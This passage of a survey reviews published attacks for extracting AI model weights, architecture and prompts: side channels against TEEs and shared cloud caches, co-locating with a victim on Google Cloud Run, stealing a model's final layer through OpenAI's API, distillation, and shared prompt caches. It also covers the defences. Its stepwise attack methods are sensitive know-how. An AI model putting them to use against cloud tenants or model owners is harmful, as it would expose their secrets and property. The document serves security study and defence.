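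*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights and biases from a small TensorFlow model inside an SGX enclave. A bias is a learned number that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. The attack exploits activation functions whose code behaves differently for different inputs, and it works only if the host can observe which parts of memory the enclave uses.

An attacker who can detect which code a neuron's activation function runs may be able to work out the neuron's weight and bias. For example, a neuron with one input computes *wx* + *b*, where *w* is the weight and *b* is the bias. Suppose its activation function switches to different code when the result passes 0, and again when it passes 4. The attacker tries different inputs and finds that the switches happen at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3. Then *w* + *b* = 0 and 3*w* + *b* = 4, so *w* = 2 and *b* = −2. The accuracy of these values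 depends on how closely the attacker can locate each switch.

Neurons deeper in a network are harder to attack because the attacker can't choose their inputs directly. A fairly simple fix is to use an activation function that always runs the same code, which removes the signal the attack relies on.

The other attack targeted systems that run only part of a model inside a TEE. TEEs on ordinary processors are slow for large models, so some systems keep a few secrets inside the TEE and send disguised weights to an unprotected GPU for the heavy arithmetic. To work faster, they prepare the random noise for the disguise in advance and reuse it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that this reuse lets an attacker recover the secrets. The attack took about six minutes to recover the secrets of one layer of a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights,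 and it scales to models with 405 billion.

This is the most serious result against a language model's weights in a TEE. The attack needed no side channel because the system's designers sent too much information out of the TEE, which otherwise kept its contents hidden. Putting the whole model inside a protected GPU would avoid the problem.

### Confidential GPUs

Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA released drivers for confidential computing on a single GPU in February 2024 and on multiple GPUs in February 2025. With these drivers, a protected virtual machine gets at least one whole GPU, so it doesn't share a GPU with other tenants. NVIDIA's design also allows a TEE to occupy a single MIG instance, which is one partition of a GPU. NVIDIA had released no driver for this by mid-2025, so Gu and colleagues couldn't check whether their memory-barrier attack works between confidential instances.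 Encrypting the traffic to a GPU would not by itself stop one instance's memory barriers from delaying another's memory loads.

The 2026 tests of confidential GPUs mostly measured speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, and the larger of its two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests than without protection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a reported loss of 4% to 8% on an H100, and notes that few tests cover models above 70 billion weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) traces the slowdown to particular hardware boundaries, and reports that changes to software and settings remove most of it. The slowdown is therefore becoming a weaker reason to go without protection.

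Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. The Blackwell study says they do. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that NVIDIA encrypts the data on its way to the GPU but keeps it there as plaintext, with access rules to stop other programs from reading it. This account is more specific, and it explains that the GPU reads all the weights on every pass, so decrypting them each time would be too slow. Either way, a co-tenant can't read the weights while the access rules hold, but anyone who got around the rules could read weights stored as plaintext.

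### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM is designed to make a model's raw bytes useless to an attacker who has already obtained them by copying the GPU's memory or recording traffic on the PCIe connection. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and places each one in a long unbroken stretch of memory, so an attacker who has the bytes can work out where each layer begins and ends.

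CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters each one over separate 2 MB pages. The GPU's address tables record where the pages are, so the model still runs normally. CloakLM also fills the PCIe connection with dummy traffic to slow down copying.

Jain and colleagues tested the defence on three language models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For Llama 3.1, it cut the share of address ranges backed by adjacent physical pages from 91% to 2%. Without the defence, an attacker with a copy of the memory and one correct answer from the model put 11 GB of that memory back in order in about eight hours. With the defence, reordering more than 64 MB in the same time was impractical. Even 64 MB, which is 32 pages, can be arranged in 32! orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

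If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, however, an attacker might match each page to the most similar page of the original instead of trying every order. Each page still holds about a million readable 16-bit weights to compare. The test covered permutations but not this matching, so it probably overstates the protection for such models.

The scrambling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU when the model started and caused no measurable delay in serving. The dummy traffic added a little over a second of loading time per billion weights. It also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which matters little when a model stays in memory for days.

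Unlike a TEE, CloakLM trusts the operating system, hypervisor and drivers of the machine that serves the model, so an attacker who controls them can read the address tables. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and exclude timing attacks. CloakLM would therefore not stop a co-tenant from identifying a model or counting its tokens, but it might help if the co-tenant found a flaw that exposed the GPU's memory.

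### What a TEE changes for each attacker

A TEE changes little for a co-tenant on the same processor. Memory encryption doesn't partition the last-level cache or the memory bandwidth, so a co-tenant can still use Prime+Probe to measure the same evictions. An ordinary co-tenant can't use the ciphertext attacks, because it can't read another customer's memory even in encrypted form. If the co-tenant breaks into the hypervisor, a TEE does help, because the weights are still encrypted.

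A TEE changes almost nothing for a client who queries the model. Yuan and colleagues assume that a protected classifier returns only its final label, which makes the model harder to imitate through queries, but the model's owner could choose to return only labels without a TEE.

Encrypted memory restricts the operator most, because copying memory no longer reveals the weights. But the operator is also best placed for side-channel attacks, since it can interrupt the protected program, watch which memory pages it uses, choose which customers share the machine and, on older AMD processors, compare the program's ciphertexts. A model owner who distrusts both the operator and other customers needs a TEE on a machine that no other customer uses. Even then, the owner depends on the serving software not to leak secrets through the side channels that AMD doesn't claim to protect against.

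## Attacks and incidents in production clouds

Most laboratory attacks on models start with the attacker's program and the model already on the same machine, with little else running. In a public cloud, an attacker must first get a program onto the machine that runs the model, then cope with noise from other customers' programs. Researchers have tested whether attacks still work under these conditions, but only against encryption software and web servers, not models.

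### Early attacks on Amazon's cloud

In *Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Zhao, Morrison and colleagues credit Ristenpart and colleagues with the first study, in 2009, of how to place a virtual machine on the same host as another customer's. Ristenpart's team probed the internal network of Amazon's EC2 service for signs that two virtual machines shared a host. In 2015, Xu and colleagues tested how well Amazon's countermeasures on EC2 worked. These network methods are now obsolete because clouds give each customer a separate private network.

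Also in 2015, İnci and colleagues used Prime+Probe on EC2's last-level cache to extract RSA encryption keys. Zhao and colleagues point out that the attack took a long time and relied on large memory pages and an older type of Intel cache, so it would not work on a modern cloud.

The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) describes a covert channel between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. The channel's designers called it "high-throughput" and said they had overcome the noise from other programs using the cache.

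### Landing beside a victim on Google Cloud Run

Google's Cloud Run service runs customers' code in containers, which are isolated packages of software. It starts containers when requests arrive, removes them after they have been idle for about 15 minutes, and doesn't let customers choose which machine they run on. Zhao and colleagues studied it using three ordinary accounts of their own, one as the attacker and two as victims.

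The researchers first needed a way to recognise a machine from inside a container. The processors in Cloud Run have a counter that starts at zero when the machine boots and rises at a fixed rate. If the counter reads 1.728 × 10¹⁵ on a 2 GHz machine, the machine booted 864,000 seconds, or ten days, ago. Two containers that calculate the same boot time, to the second, are almost certainly on the same machine. The method made no mistakes in 14 of 15 large tests. Cloud Run's newer environment hides the counter's true starting point, but a program there can still read the counter's exact frequency, which narrows the choice to about two machines.

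The researchers then worked out how Cloud Run places containers. It usually puts one account's containers on a fixed group of machines and often uses a different group for another account. An attacker who simply starts thousands of containers may therefore never share a machine with the victim. But when demand for a service stays high, Cloud Run spreads that service's containers over many more machines, and an attacker can create such demand artificially.

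The table shows the share of the victim's containers that shared a machine with an attacker's container. The victim ran 100 containers in the second strategy's standard test.

| Data centre | Victim | Simply starting 4,800 containers | Exploiting load balancing | Average cost of the second strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | First account | 0% | 97.7% | $24 |
| us-east1 | Second account | 0% | 99.7% | $24 |
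| us-central1 | First account | 0% | 61.3% | $23 |
| us-central1 | Second account | 81.0% | 90.0% | $23 |
| us-west1 | First account | 100.0% | 100.0% | $27 |
| us-west1 | Second account | 0% | 100.0% | $27 |

The us-central1 data centre was the largest, with at least 1,702 machines running Cloud Run, and the attacker occupied 904 of them at once. In the newer environment, the second strategy reached between 40.7% and 97.3% of the victim's containers.

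The attack's low cost does not include some of the preparation. Google limits new accounts, sometimes to ten containers per service, and an attacker would need several months of steady use to qualify for more. Google classified the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

The researchers varied the victim from 20 to 200 containers with little effect on the results, but did not test a victim with only one. If all containers are equally easy to reach, the attacker's chance of landing beside a single one is the percentage in the table, which is at least 61% with the second strategy. If a company instead served its model from a virtual machine that runs for months, an attacker would have much longer to work, but the researchers did not test how easily an attacker could land beside it.

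### Microsoft's scheduler and the price of avoiding neighbours

Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, also placed programs from different accounts on the same machine in Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for short-lived programs. They developed a general method for working out how a cloud assigns programs to machines. The attacker runs one program repeatedly, then runs it alongside an identical copy, and then tries versions that need different software packages. The attacker then infers the assignment rules from which machines ran the programs each time.

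Some of these rules make programs start faster but also help an attacker. One scheduler that Shao and colleagues simulated assigns each function to a machine according to the largest package the function needs, because that machine may already have a copy. An attacker who knows which package the victim uses can request the same one and may be placed on the same machine. On Cloud Run, however, Zhao and colleagues found that copying the victim's processor and memory settings gave no significant advantage. An attacker therefore has to study each cloud separately.

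Shao and colleagues propose Double-Dip, a scheduler that offers "soft" isolation between users. The alternative is a dedicated host, but the cheapest cost $323 a month at AWS and $444 at Azure, more than ten times the cost of running the same workload as short-lived functions. The extra cost should matter less to the owner of a large model, who may need most of a machine anyway.

### Mapping the cache amid other customers' noise

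In a second 2024 study, Zhao and colleagues began with the attacker already on the same Cloud Run machine as the victim. They found that background programs accessed each set of the last-level cache an average of 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 on a quiet laboratory machine. The eviction-set methods they tried did about as badly between 3 and 5 a.m. as during the day. They suspect that Google shuts down spare machines when demand falls, which keeps the remaining ones busy.

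The noise makes it hard to build eviction sets, which are groups of the attacker's own blocks that fill one cache set. An attacker can choose where a block sits within a 4 KB page but not where the page sits in physical memory. On the most common Cloud Run processor, a block at a given position in its page could therefore be in any of 896 sets, 32 in each of 28 slices. A page has 64 such positions, so the whole cache has 64 × 896 = 57,344 sets.

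To build an eviction set, the attacker loads a test block, reads a group of other blocks, and checks whether the test block is still in the cache. If a neighbour evicts the test block in the meantime, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion. One existing method needed about 4.6 milliseconds to find its first matching block, long enough for neighbours to use that part of the cache about 53 times. Another method read many blocks in parallel and needed 0.13 milliseconds for a comparable test, but it had only an 18% chance of finishing undisturbed.

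The best existing method succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory and 56% on Cloud Run. At that rate, mapping all 57,344 sets would have taken 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run stops a request after at most an hour.

Zhao and colleagues made the search much faster, partly by first using the smaller L2 cache to rule out blocks. Two blocks that belong in different L2 sets cannot belong in the same LLC set, so this check removes about 15 of every 16 candidates.

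They then used a binary search. The attacker reads the first half of the remaining list and checks whether the test block is gone. If it is, the attacker tries a shorter stretch of the list; otherwise, a longer one. Each test halves the number of candidates, so about ten tests are enough to find one matching block in a list of 1,000. The attacker repeats the search until there are enough blocks to fill the set.

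With both changes, mapping all 57,344 sets on Cloud Run took an average of 2.4 minutes. The median success rate was 99.1%, but the average was 92.6% because the method did badly on some machines.

### Recovering most of a signing secret in 19 seconds

The complete attack targeted a web service that signed messages with an old version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The researchers chose this version for a known weakness. Each signature uses a new secret number, called a nonce, which here had 571 bits. The program processes the bits one at a time, and a 0 and a 1 take the same time but use different lines of code. An attacker who can see when the program uses one of these lines can read the bits.

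The attack combined the positions of a co-tenant and a client.

1. The attacker mapped the 896 cache sets that could hold the relevant line. It knew the line's position within a page because the library is public.
2. It sent requests to make the victim sign messages, and recorded the activity in each set for half a millisecond.
3. It looked for a set with the right rhythm, since the program could use the line every 4,850 cycles, or about 412,000 times per second at 2 GHz.
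4. It then recorded ten signatures from that set.

The rhythm mattered because counting accesses did not identify the correct set. In one example, the correct set had 50 accesses in a tenth of a millisecond and an unrelated set had 48. Breaking each recording down into frequencies produced a clear peak at the expected frequency only for the correct set.

Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on 52 pairs of containers and found a signal in 47. They recorded 470 signatures and extracted a median of 81% and an average of 68% of the nonce bits. About 3% of the extracted bits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to get onto the victim's machine. An attacker can calculate the signing key from enough nonce bits across several signatures, but these figures cover only the nonce bits.

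The 19 seconds also doesn't include mapping the entire cache, which was a separate test. When the attacker knew the line's position within a page, the attack found the correct set in 94.1% of attempts, and successful searches took 6.1 seconds on average. When the attacker had to search every set, the attack succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and took about three minutes.

The attack monitored the processor's cache directory, which Intel's CAT partitioning leaves shared, so turning on CAT probably would not have stopped it. A provider would have to divide the directory too, as Microsoft's Marghera prototype does on one AMD processor.

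### From a signing key to a model

The methods for mapping the cache and finding a signal do not depend on what the victim computes. Cache Telepathy recovers a model's architecture by checking the cache every 2,000 cycles. In a Cloud Run test with a cooperating sender, Zhao and colleagues detected 84.1% of accesses spaced 2,000 cycles apart, compared with 15.4% for the better of two earlier methods. Noise alone therefore doesn't seem enough to rule out an attack on a model's architecture.

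A model's architecture may be an easier target than a nonce in one respect, because a model runs the same layers for every request. The attacker can combine hundreds of recordings and average out much of the noise, whereas a program uses each nonce only once, which gives the attacker one chance to observe each bit. Averaging would help because neighbours would use a typical cache set about five times during one of the 900,000-cycle strips in the Cache Telepathy recording, assuming a 2 GHz processor.

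Other conditions favour the model's owner. The attacker knew where to look in OpenSSL because the library is public, but an attacker targeting a compiled model might have to search the whole cache. A busy server may also mix the patterns of several requests together. The attack would not work if a separate GPU multiplied the matrices.

Even a faster or less noisy version of the same attack would not reveal the weights, because, unlike the old signing code, an ordinary layer accesses memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the secret values.

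### What AWS wrote about these attacks

Zhao and colleagues say AWS's security white paper explicitly rules out Prime+Probe on the last-level cache as impractical. They cite the 2022 edition, and its French version supports their reading. In the French version, AWS accepts that two cooperating programs could use the cache to send a very weak signal, but says that in practice this is not a side channel.

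AWS gave several reasons, which later or earlier work has undermined.

| Reason in the 2022 edition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The last-level cache holds only data that programs rarely use | By evicting entries from the cache directory, an attacker can make a program fetch even frequently used data again |
| An attacker needs a very large number of samples to overcome the noise | The complete Cloud Run attack took 19 seconds on average |
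| No practical attack exists when customers do not share memory pages | İnci and colleagues had used Prime+Probe to extract keys on EC2 in 2015, though on older hardware |

The February 2024 edition no longer contains this passage. AWS still claims "very strong mitigations against the possibility of practical side-channel attacks", but it doesn't say whether these mitigations cover attacks on the last-level cache.

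Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their attack on Google's cloud, not on AWS. They think AWS and Azure may also be vulnerable, because the methods should work on any modern Intel server with the same type of cache. On AWS, the attack would also need an instance size that shares its cache with other customers. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues write in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (2025) that cloud providers remain sceptical that attackers can get onto the same machine as a victim and overcome the noise.

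### Two old processor flaws on Google's cloud and Amazon's

Cache timing reveals which memory a program uses, but some processor flaws let an attacker read the memory's contents. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the result, but the data they loaded may stay in the cache, and an attacker can work out its value from timing.

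*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues) combined two old flaws of this kind. The first, L1TF, became public in 2018 and affects older Intel processors. It lets a malicious virtual machine read whatever is in its core's L1 cache. Google and AWS had limited the damage by clearing the L1 cache at certain context switches and by keeping different customers off the same core. But the hypervisor still has to run on the virtual machine's core from time to time, and it may load data into the cache.

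The second flaw was in the hypervisor's code. Before reading an entry in a list, the code checked that the requested position was within the list. An attacker could train the processor to predict that the check would succeed, and then request a position far outside the list. The processor would load the data from that location into the L1 cache before the check failed. This was harmless on its own because the attacker couldn't see the data, but L1TF let the attacker read it. Together, the two flaws let the attacker read any memory in the hypervisor's address space.

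The researchers tried the same attack on older machine types at both companies.

| | Google Cloud, N1 type | AWS, C5 type |
|---|---|---|
| Processor vulnerable to L1TF | Yes | Yes |
| Usable flaw in the hypervisor | Yes | Yes |
| Customers' memory in the hypervisor's address space | Yes | No |
| Share of bytes read correctly, at about one byte per second | About 50% | About 95% |
| What leaked | A web server's private key | Non-sensitive data about the host |

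On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the complete key, and the successful ones took 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time went into finding the attacker's starting point in memory, which could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. When the researchers added three virtual machines that constantly used the cache, disk and network, all ten further attempts succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

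On AWS, the attacker read the hypervisor's data more accurately and discovered that the two victims existed, but could not read any of their data. The hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its address space, so it could not load that memory into the cache by mistake. AWS had already said this design gives Nitro "natural immunity" to L1TF. The experiment supports that claim for customers' main memory but not for the host's own data. Hertogh and colleagues did not check whether customer data might leak from other places, such as input and output buffers.

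Google had an undisclosed defence that reduced the attack's accuracy. In 2020 it had also searched its hypervisor code for this kind of flaw, but it missed the one the researchers used. AWS's designers only had to decide which memory the hypervisor could do without, rather than find every flaw in advance.

The researchers had permission from both providers and rented whole machines, so no other customer was at risk. The providers confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker could read on a shared machine, but not how easily the attacker could get onto the same machine as a particular victim.

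The researchers reported the attack in May 2025 and published it that August. AWS and Google patched the flaw in the hypervisor. Google also began keeping sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's normal address space on affected machines. It paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given.

At one byte per second, the leak would take almost 890 years to copy the 28 GB of weights in a 14-billion-weight model, even without errors. But the attacker needed only about 25 minutes to read the web server's key after finding where it was in memory. If a server holds a similar key or a password for the stored weights, an attacker could use it to download the entire model.

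### Leaks that bypass the timing question

Graf and colleagues at ETH Zurich disclosed another attack on virtual machines, VMScape, in September 2025. A malicious virtual machine influenced the predictions the processor made while running QEMU, a program on the host that manages virtual machines. This made QEMU leak its memory at about 32 bytes per second on one generation of AMD processors. The researchers used the attack to recover a disk encryption key on their own machine. At that speed, copying 28 GB would take about 28 years, so here too a small secret is the more realistic target. Linux developers responded by changing Linux to clear the processor's stored predictions before control passes from a virtual machine to a program like QEMU.

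Some leaks do not depend on timing. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast memory inside their compute units between programs, so one program could read data left by the previous one. On an AMD desktop GPU, the researchers used this data to reconstruct a language model's answers. They did not find the flaw in the NVIDIA GPUs they tested, and their demonstration was not an attack on a cloud customer. Clearing the memory between programs fixes the leak, but dividing the cache would have no effect on it.

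Platforms that run models for many customers have also had ordinary software flaws. In 2024 the security company Wiz reported that it had uploaded malicious models to two such platforms, Hugging Face and Replicate, and gained access that could have exposed other customers' private models or data. In 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container take control of the host.

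An attacker who takes control of the host in this way may be able to copy a model's files directly, which could reveal all the weights in minutes. Running each container in its own virtual machine would add another barrier. For a platform that relies on containers alone, fixing these flaws is probably more urgent than partitioning the cache.

### Why thefts might go unnoticed

Zhao, Shao, Hertogh and their colleagues attacked victims that they had set up themselves, so their experiments are not evidence that anyone has stolen a model through a hardware side channel. Hertogh and colleagues write that before their work there had been no reports of realistic attacks on real clouds using flaws of this kind. They also suggest that such reports might be rare because attacks can go undetected. They worked on the two clouds for several months, and both companies told them that no monitoring system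 had detected the attack. The systems that missed it included one that Google has used since 2018 to look for certain attacks based on L1TF.

In a side-channel attack, a program mostly reads its own memory and checks the time, so an ordinary security log has little to record. The model's owner loses no files and may see no unusual requests. If a competitor later releases a similar architecture, the owner will struggle to tell whether the competitor copied it, read about it or arrived at it independently.

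If victims or providers noticed one such theft in 50, there would be a 67% chance that 20 thefts would all go unnoticed (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The true detection rate is unknown, but the experience of Hertogh and colleagues suggests that it could be very low.

Attackers may also have avoided hardware side channels because other methods are easier. A stolen password or a flaw in a container can give them the complete weights. A lack of known thefts would then be little evidence of how well the hardware isolates customers.

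## Extraction through the model's own interface

An outsider can also learn about a model without sharing a cache, a GPU or a machine with it. A client can send requests to the model and read the replies. A network observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record a user's encrypted traffic but not read it.

Isolation between tenants can't stop either attack, and both would work just as well in a data centre that held only one model. Isolation keeps one customer's program from affecting another's, but a model's replies have to leave the machine, and both their content and their timing depend on the model. A remote client can time the answers even from the processor that Lau and colleagues proved free of timing leaks between programs.

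### What output scores reveal

A language model chooses the next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The final layer holds *h* weights for each token. To get a token's score, the model multiplies each of that token's weights by the corresponding number in the list and adds up the results.

Take a model of width 2 with four tokens. Three prompts produce the internal numbers (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

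| Token | Weights in the final layer | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A client who sees only the scores can notice that the third column is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because the model makes all four scores from two numbers, so the client learns that the width is 2. In general, the table of scores is the final layer multiplied by a table with *h* rows, so it can't have more than *h* independent columns.

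The client can also recover the final layer from the scores, except for an unknown change of coordinates, here a 2-by-2 matrix. The first two columns give A the pair (1, 3), B the pair (2, 1) and C the pair (3, 4). C's pair is the sum of A's and B's, just as C's true weights are the sum of A's and B's true weights.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests, returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising the scores of a few tokens at a time, the researchers could work out all the scores.

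The researchers found widths of 1,024 for the model ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. Extracting the whole final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, finding the width cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

These weights came from commercial models, and none of the attacks between tenants has recovered such weights without the victim's cooperation. But they came from only one layer. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, a public model, the final layer holds 131 million weights (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, where the calculations involve more than a single multiplication.

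OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested removing the option to raise a token's score, or refusing it in requests that also ask for probabilities. The second change is weaker because a client who can't see probabilities can still raise a token's score until the model picks that token. The increase needed shows how far the token's score was below the top score. The best attack using this method needed about 15 times as many queries. Another suggested defence adds random numbers to the final layer's input, which made a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

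### Distillation

A competitor may be able to imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student has its own architecture and weights, but it imitates whichever skills the answers demonstrate.

The number of answers needed can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. That model was already capable, and these examples would not have been enough to train one from scratch. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading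 model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also say that the companies used resellers and proxy services to hide their identities and get around regional restrictions, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

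The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models later in 2025. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the advisory's details, though it doesn't disprove the accusation.

Chinese officials rejected the advisory. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks that July, when they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing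 specific.

The two sides disagree more about whether distillation is wrong and how much it matters than about whether it happens. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

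Hardware isolation has no bearing on this dispute, because the model answers queries just as it does for any paying customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI instead advise companies to look for unusual prompts, accounts and volumes of use, and to alter the model's answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Altering answers has a drawback that monitoring does not, since an honest customer who comes under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

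### A network's depth from its running time

A neural network runs its layers one after another, so a deeper network usually takes longer. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) used this to estimate the number of layers in a network. They timed 100 networks of different depths on one type of processor and trained a program to predict depth from time. They then tested the program on three image-recognition networks.

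| True number of layers | Prediction before rounding | Prediction after rounding up |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 11 | 10.15 | 11 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 13 |

The researchers counted all three as correct, but they always rounded up. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 layers for the second network. On their wider collection of networks, the method's typical error was about two layers.

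The main difficulty in inferring a network's depth from timing is that wider layers also take longer. One version of the 16-layer network VGG16 took 0.86 seconds, while a version of the 19-layer VGG19 took 0.55 seconds. An attacker who knows only the time could easily mistake the VGG16 version for the deeper network.

Knowing the number of layers was useful mainly as a starting point. Duddu and colleagues fixed that number, searched 50 possible designs, and trained them to copy a target's answers, which is a form of distillation. The best copies were within five percentage points of the targets' accuracy.

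The researchers ran the networks on their own machine and used a clock that ignored time spent on other programs. A remote client would also measure network delays and any wait for other users' requests. The researchers discuss subtracting these delays but did not test this. Their result shows that depth affects running time, but not that a client could measure the effect on a busy service. Even if a client could, it would learn only the network's depth, whereas attacks through a shared processor cache have recovered the sizes of individual layers.

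### Prompt caches that customers shared

A more reliable timing signal comes from prompt caching, the reuse of stored results for prompts that begin with the same text. If customers share the cache, one who receives a fast first token can infer that another recently sent a prompt with the same opening text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another account. Because the letters were random, nobody else could have sent the same beginning. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if the chance of it arising without caching was less than one in 100 million.

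They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, which matched OpenAI's documentation. One test cost at most $8.44.

This shows that a client could check a guess about another customer's prompt, which is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu, Li and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra matching token, and a single wrong token would make a reconstruction fail. Measurements were also hard to repeat, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache. The signal weakened as prompts fell below about 1,000 tokens. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PromptPeek, an attack from separate work, did reconstruct prompts token by token, by exploiting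 how popular serving programs share caches and schedule requests.

The amount of information leaked also depends on the service. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the signal depends jointly on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. Gu, Li and colleagues found no clear effect of model size at the one provider where they varied it.

The audit also revealed information about the architecture of OpenAI's embedding model. Embedding models are mainly either decoder-only models, in which the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, or encoders, in which they depend on the whole text. Suppose a client sends "Please send the parcel to Leeds" and then "Please send the parcel to York". A decoder-only model can reuse its results for the first five words, but an encoder has to recompute them because the new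 last word changes the results for every other word.

OpenAI's model responded faster to prompts with the same beginning and different endings. Assuming it is a transformer like other models of this kind, it must be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The response times therefore leaked information about the architecture of a commercial model, but they only distinguish between two broad types and do not reveal the number or size of the layers.

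### A partition made in software

The remedy for the privacy leak is to give each customer a separate prompt cache. This is cache partitioning again, but done by the serving program rather than the processor. Just as DAWG stops a program from getting cache hits on data that another program cached, separate prompt caches stop a customer from getting hits on another customer's prompts.

One way to do this is to add a salt, a value that differs for each customer. The software looks up stored results under a label that it computes from the text. If it includes the salt in the calculation, the same text gets a different label for each customer, so an attacker who guesses another customer's prompt exactly won't find that customer's stored results.

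After the audit, at least five providers made changes, and some stopped sharing caches between organisations. But separate caches don't hide the type of model, because a client can still test for it with two prompts of its own. To hide it, a provider would have to switch caching off or delay cached answers until they take as long as uncached ones. With a delay, the provider would still save computing time, but customers would lose the extra speed.

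Researchers disagree about how much efficiency a service loses by giving each user a separate cache. Gu, Li and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. Yan and Zhang say the main drawback is that users can't share cached prompt beginnings. The loss probably depends on the service. If thousands of users reach a model through the same application, which puts the same long instructions before each question, separate caches would make the model process those instructions again for every user.

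The partition also has to separate users who don't trust each other. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this in late 2025 with OpenRouter, which passes its users' requests on to many model providers. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept different accounts' caches separate when Fahey sent them requests directly. But OpenRouter normally sends everyone's requests under its own account, so each provider treated all OpenRouter users as one customer.

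| Provider | Two accounts, contacted directly | Two OpenRouter users |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Usage figures showed a 100% hit rate |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | First token after 0.386 seconds instead of 0.428 |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Usage figures showed hits in 4.8% of requests |

For Groq and OpenAI, the attacker didn't need to time the replies, because they included the number of tokens read from the cache. Users did not share a cache when they supplied their own accounts with the providers. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, and OpenRouter acknowledged the report. Fahey tested only one model per provider and showed that users shared a cache, but did not reconstruct anyone's prompt.

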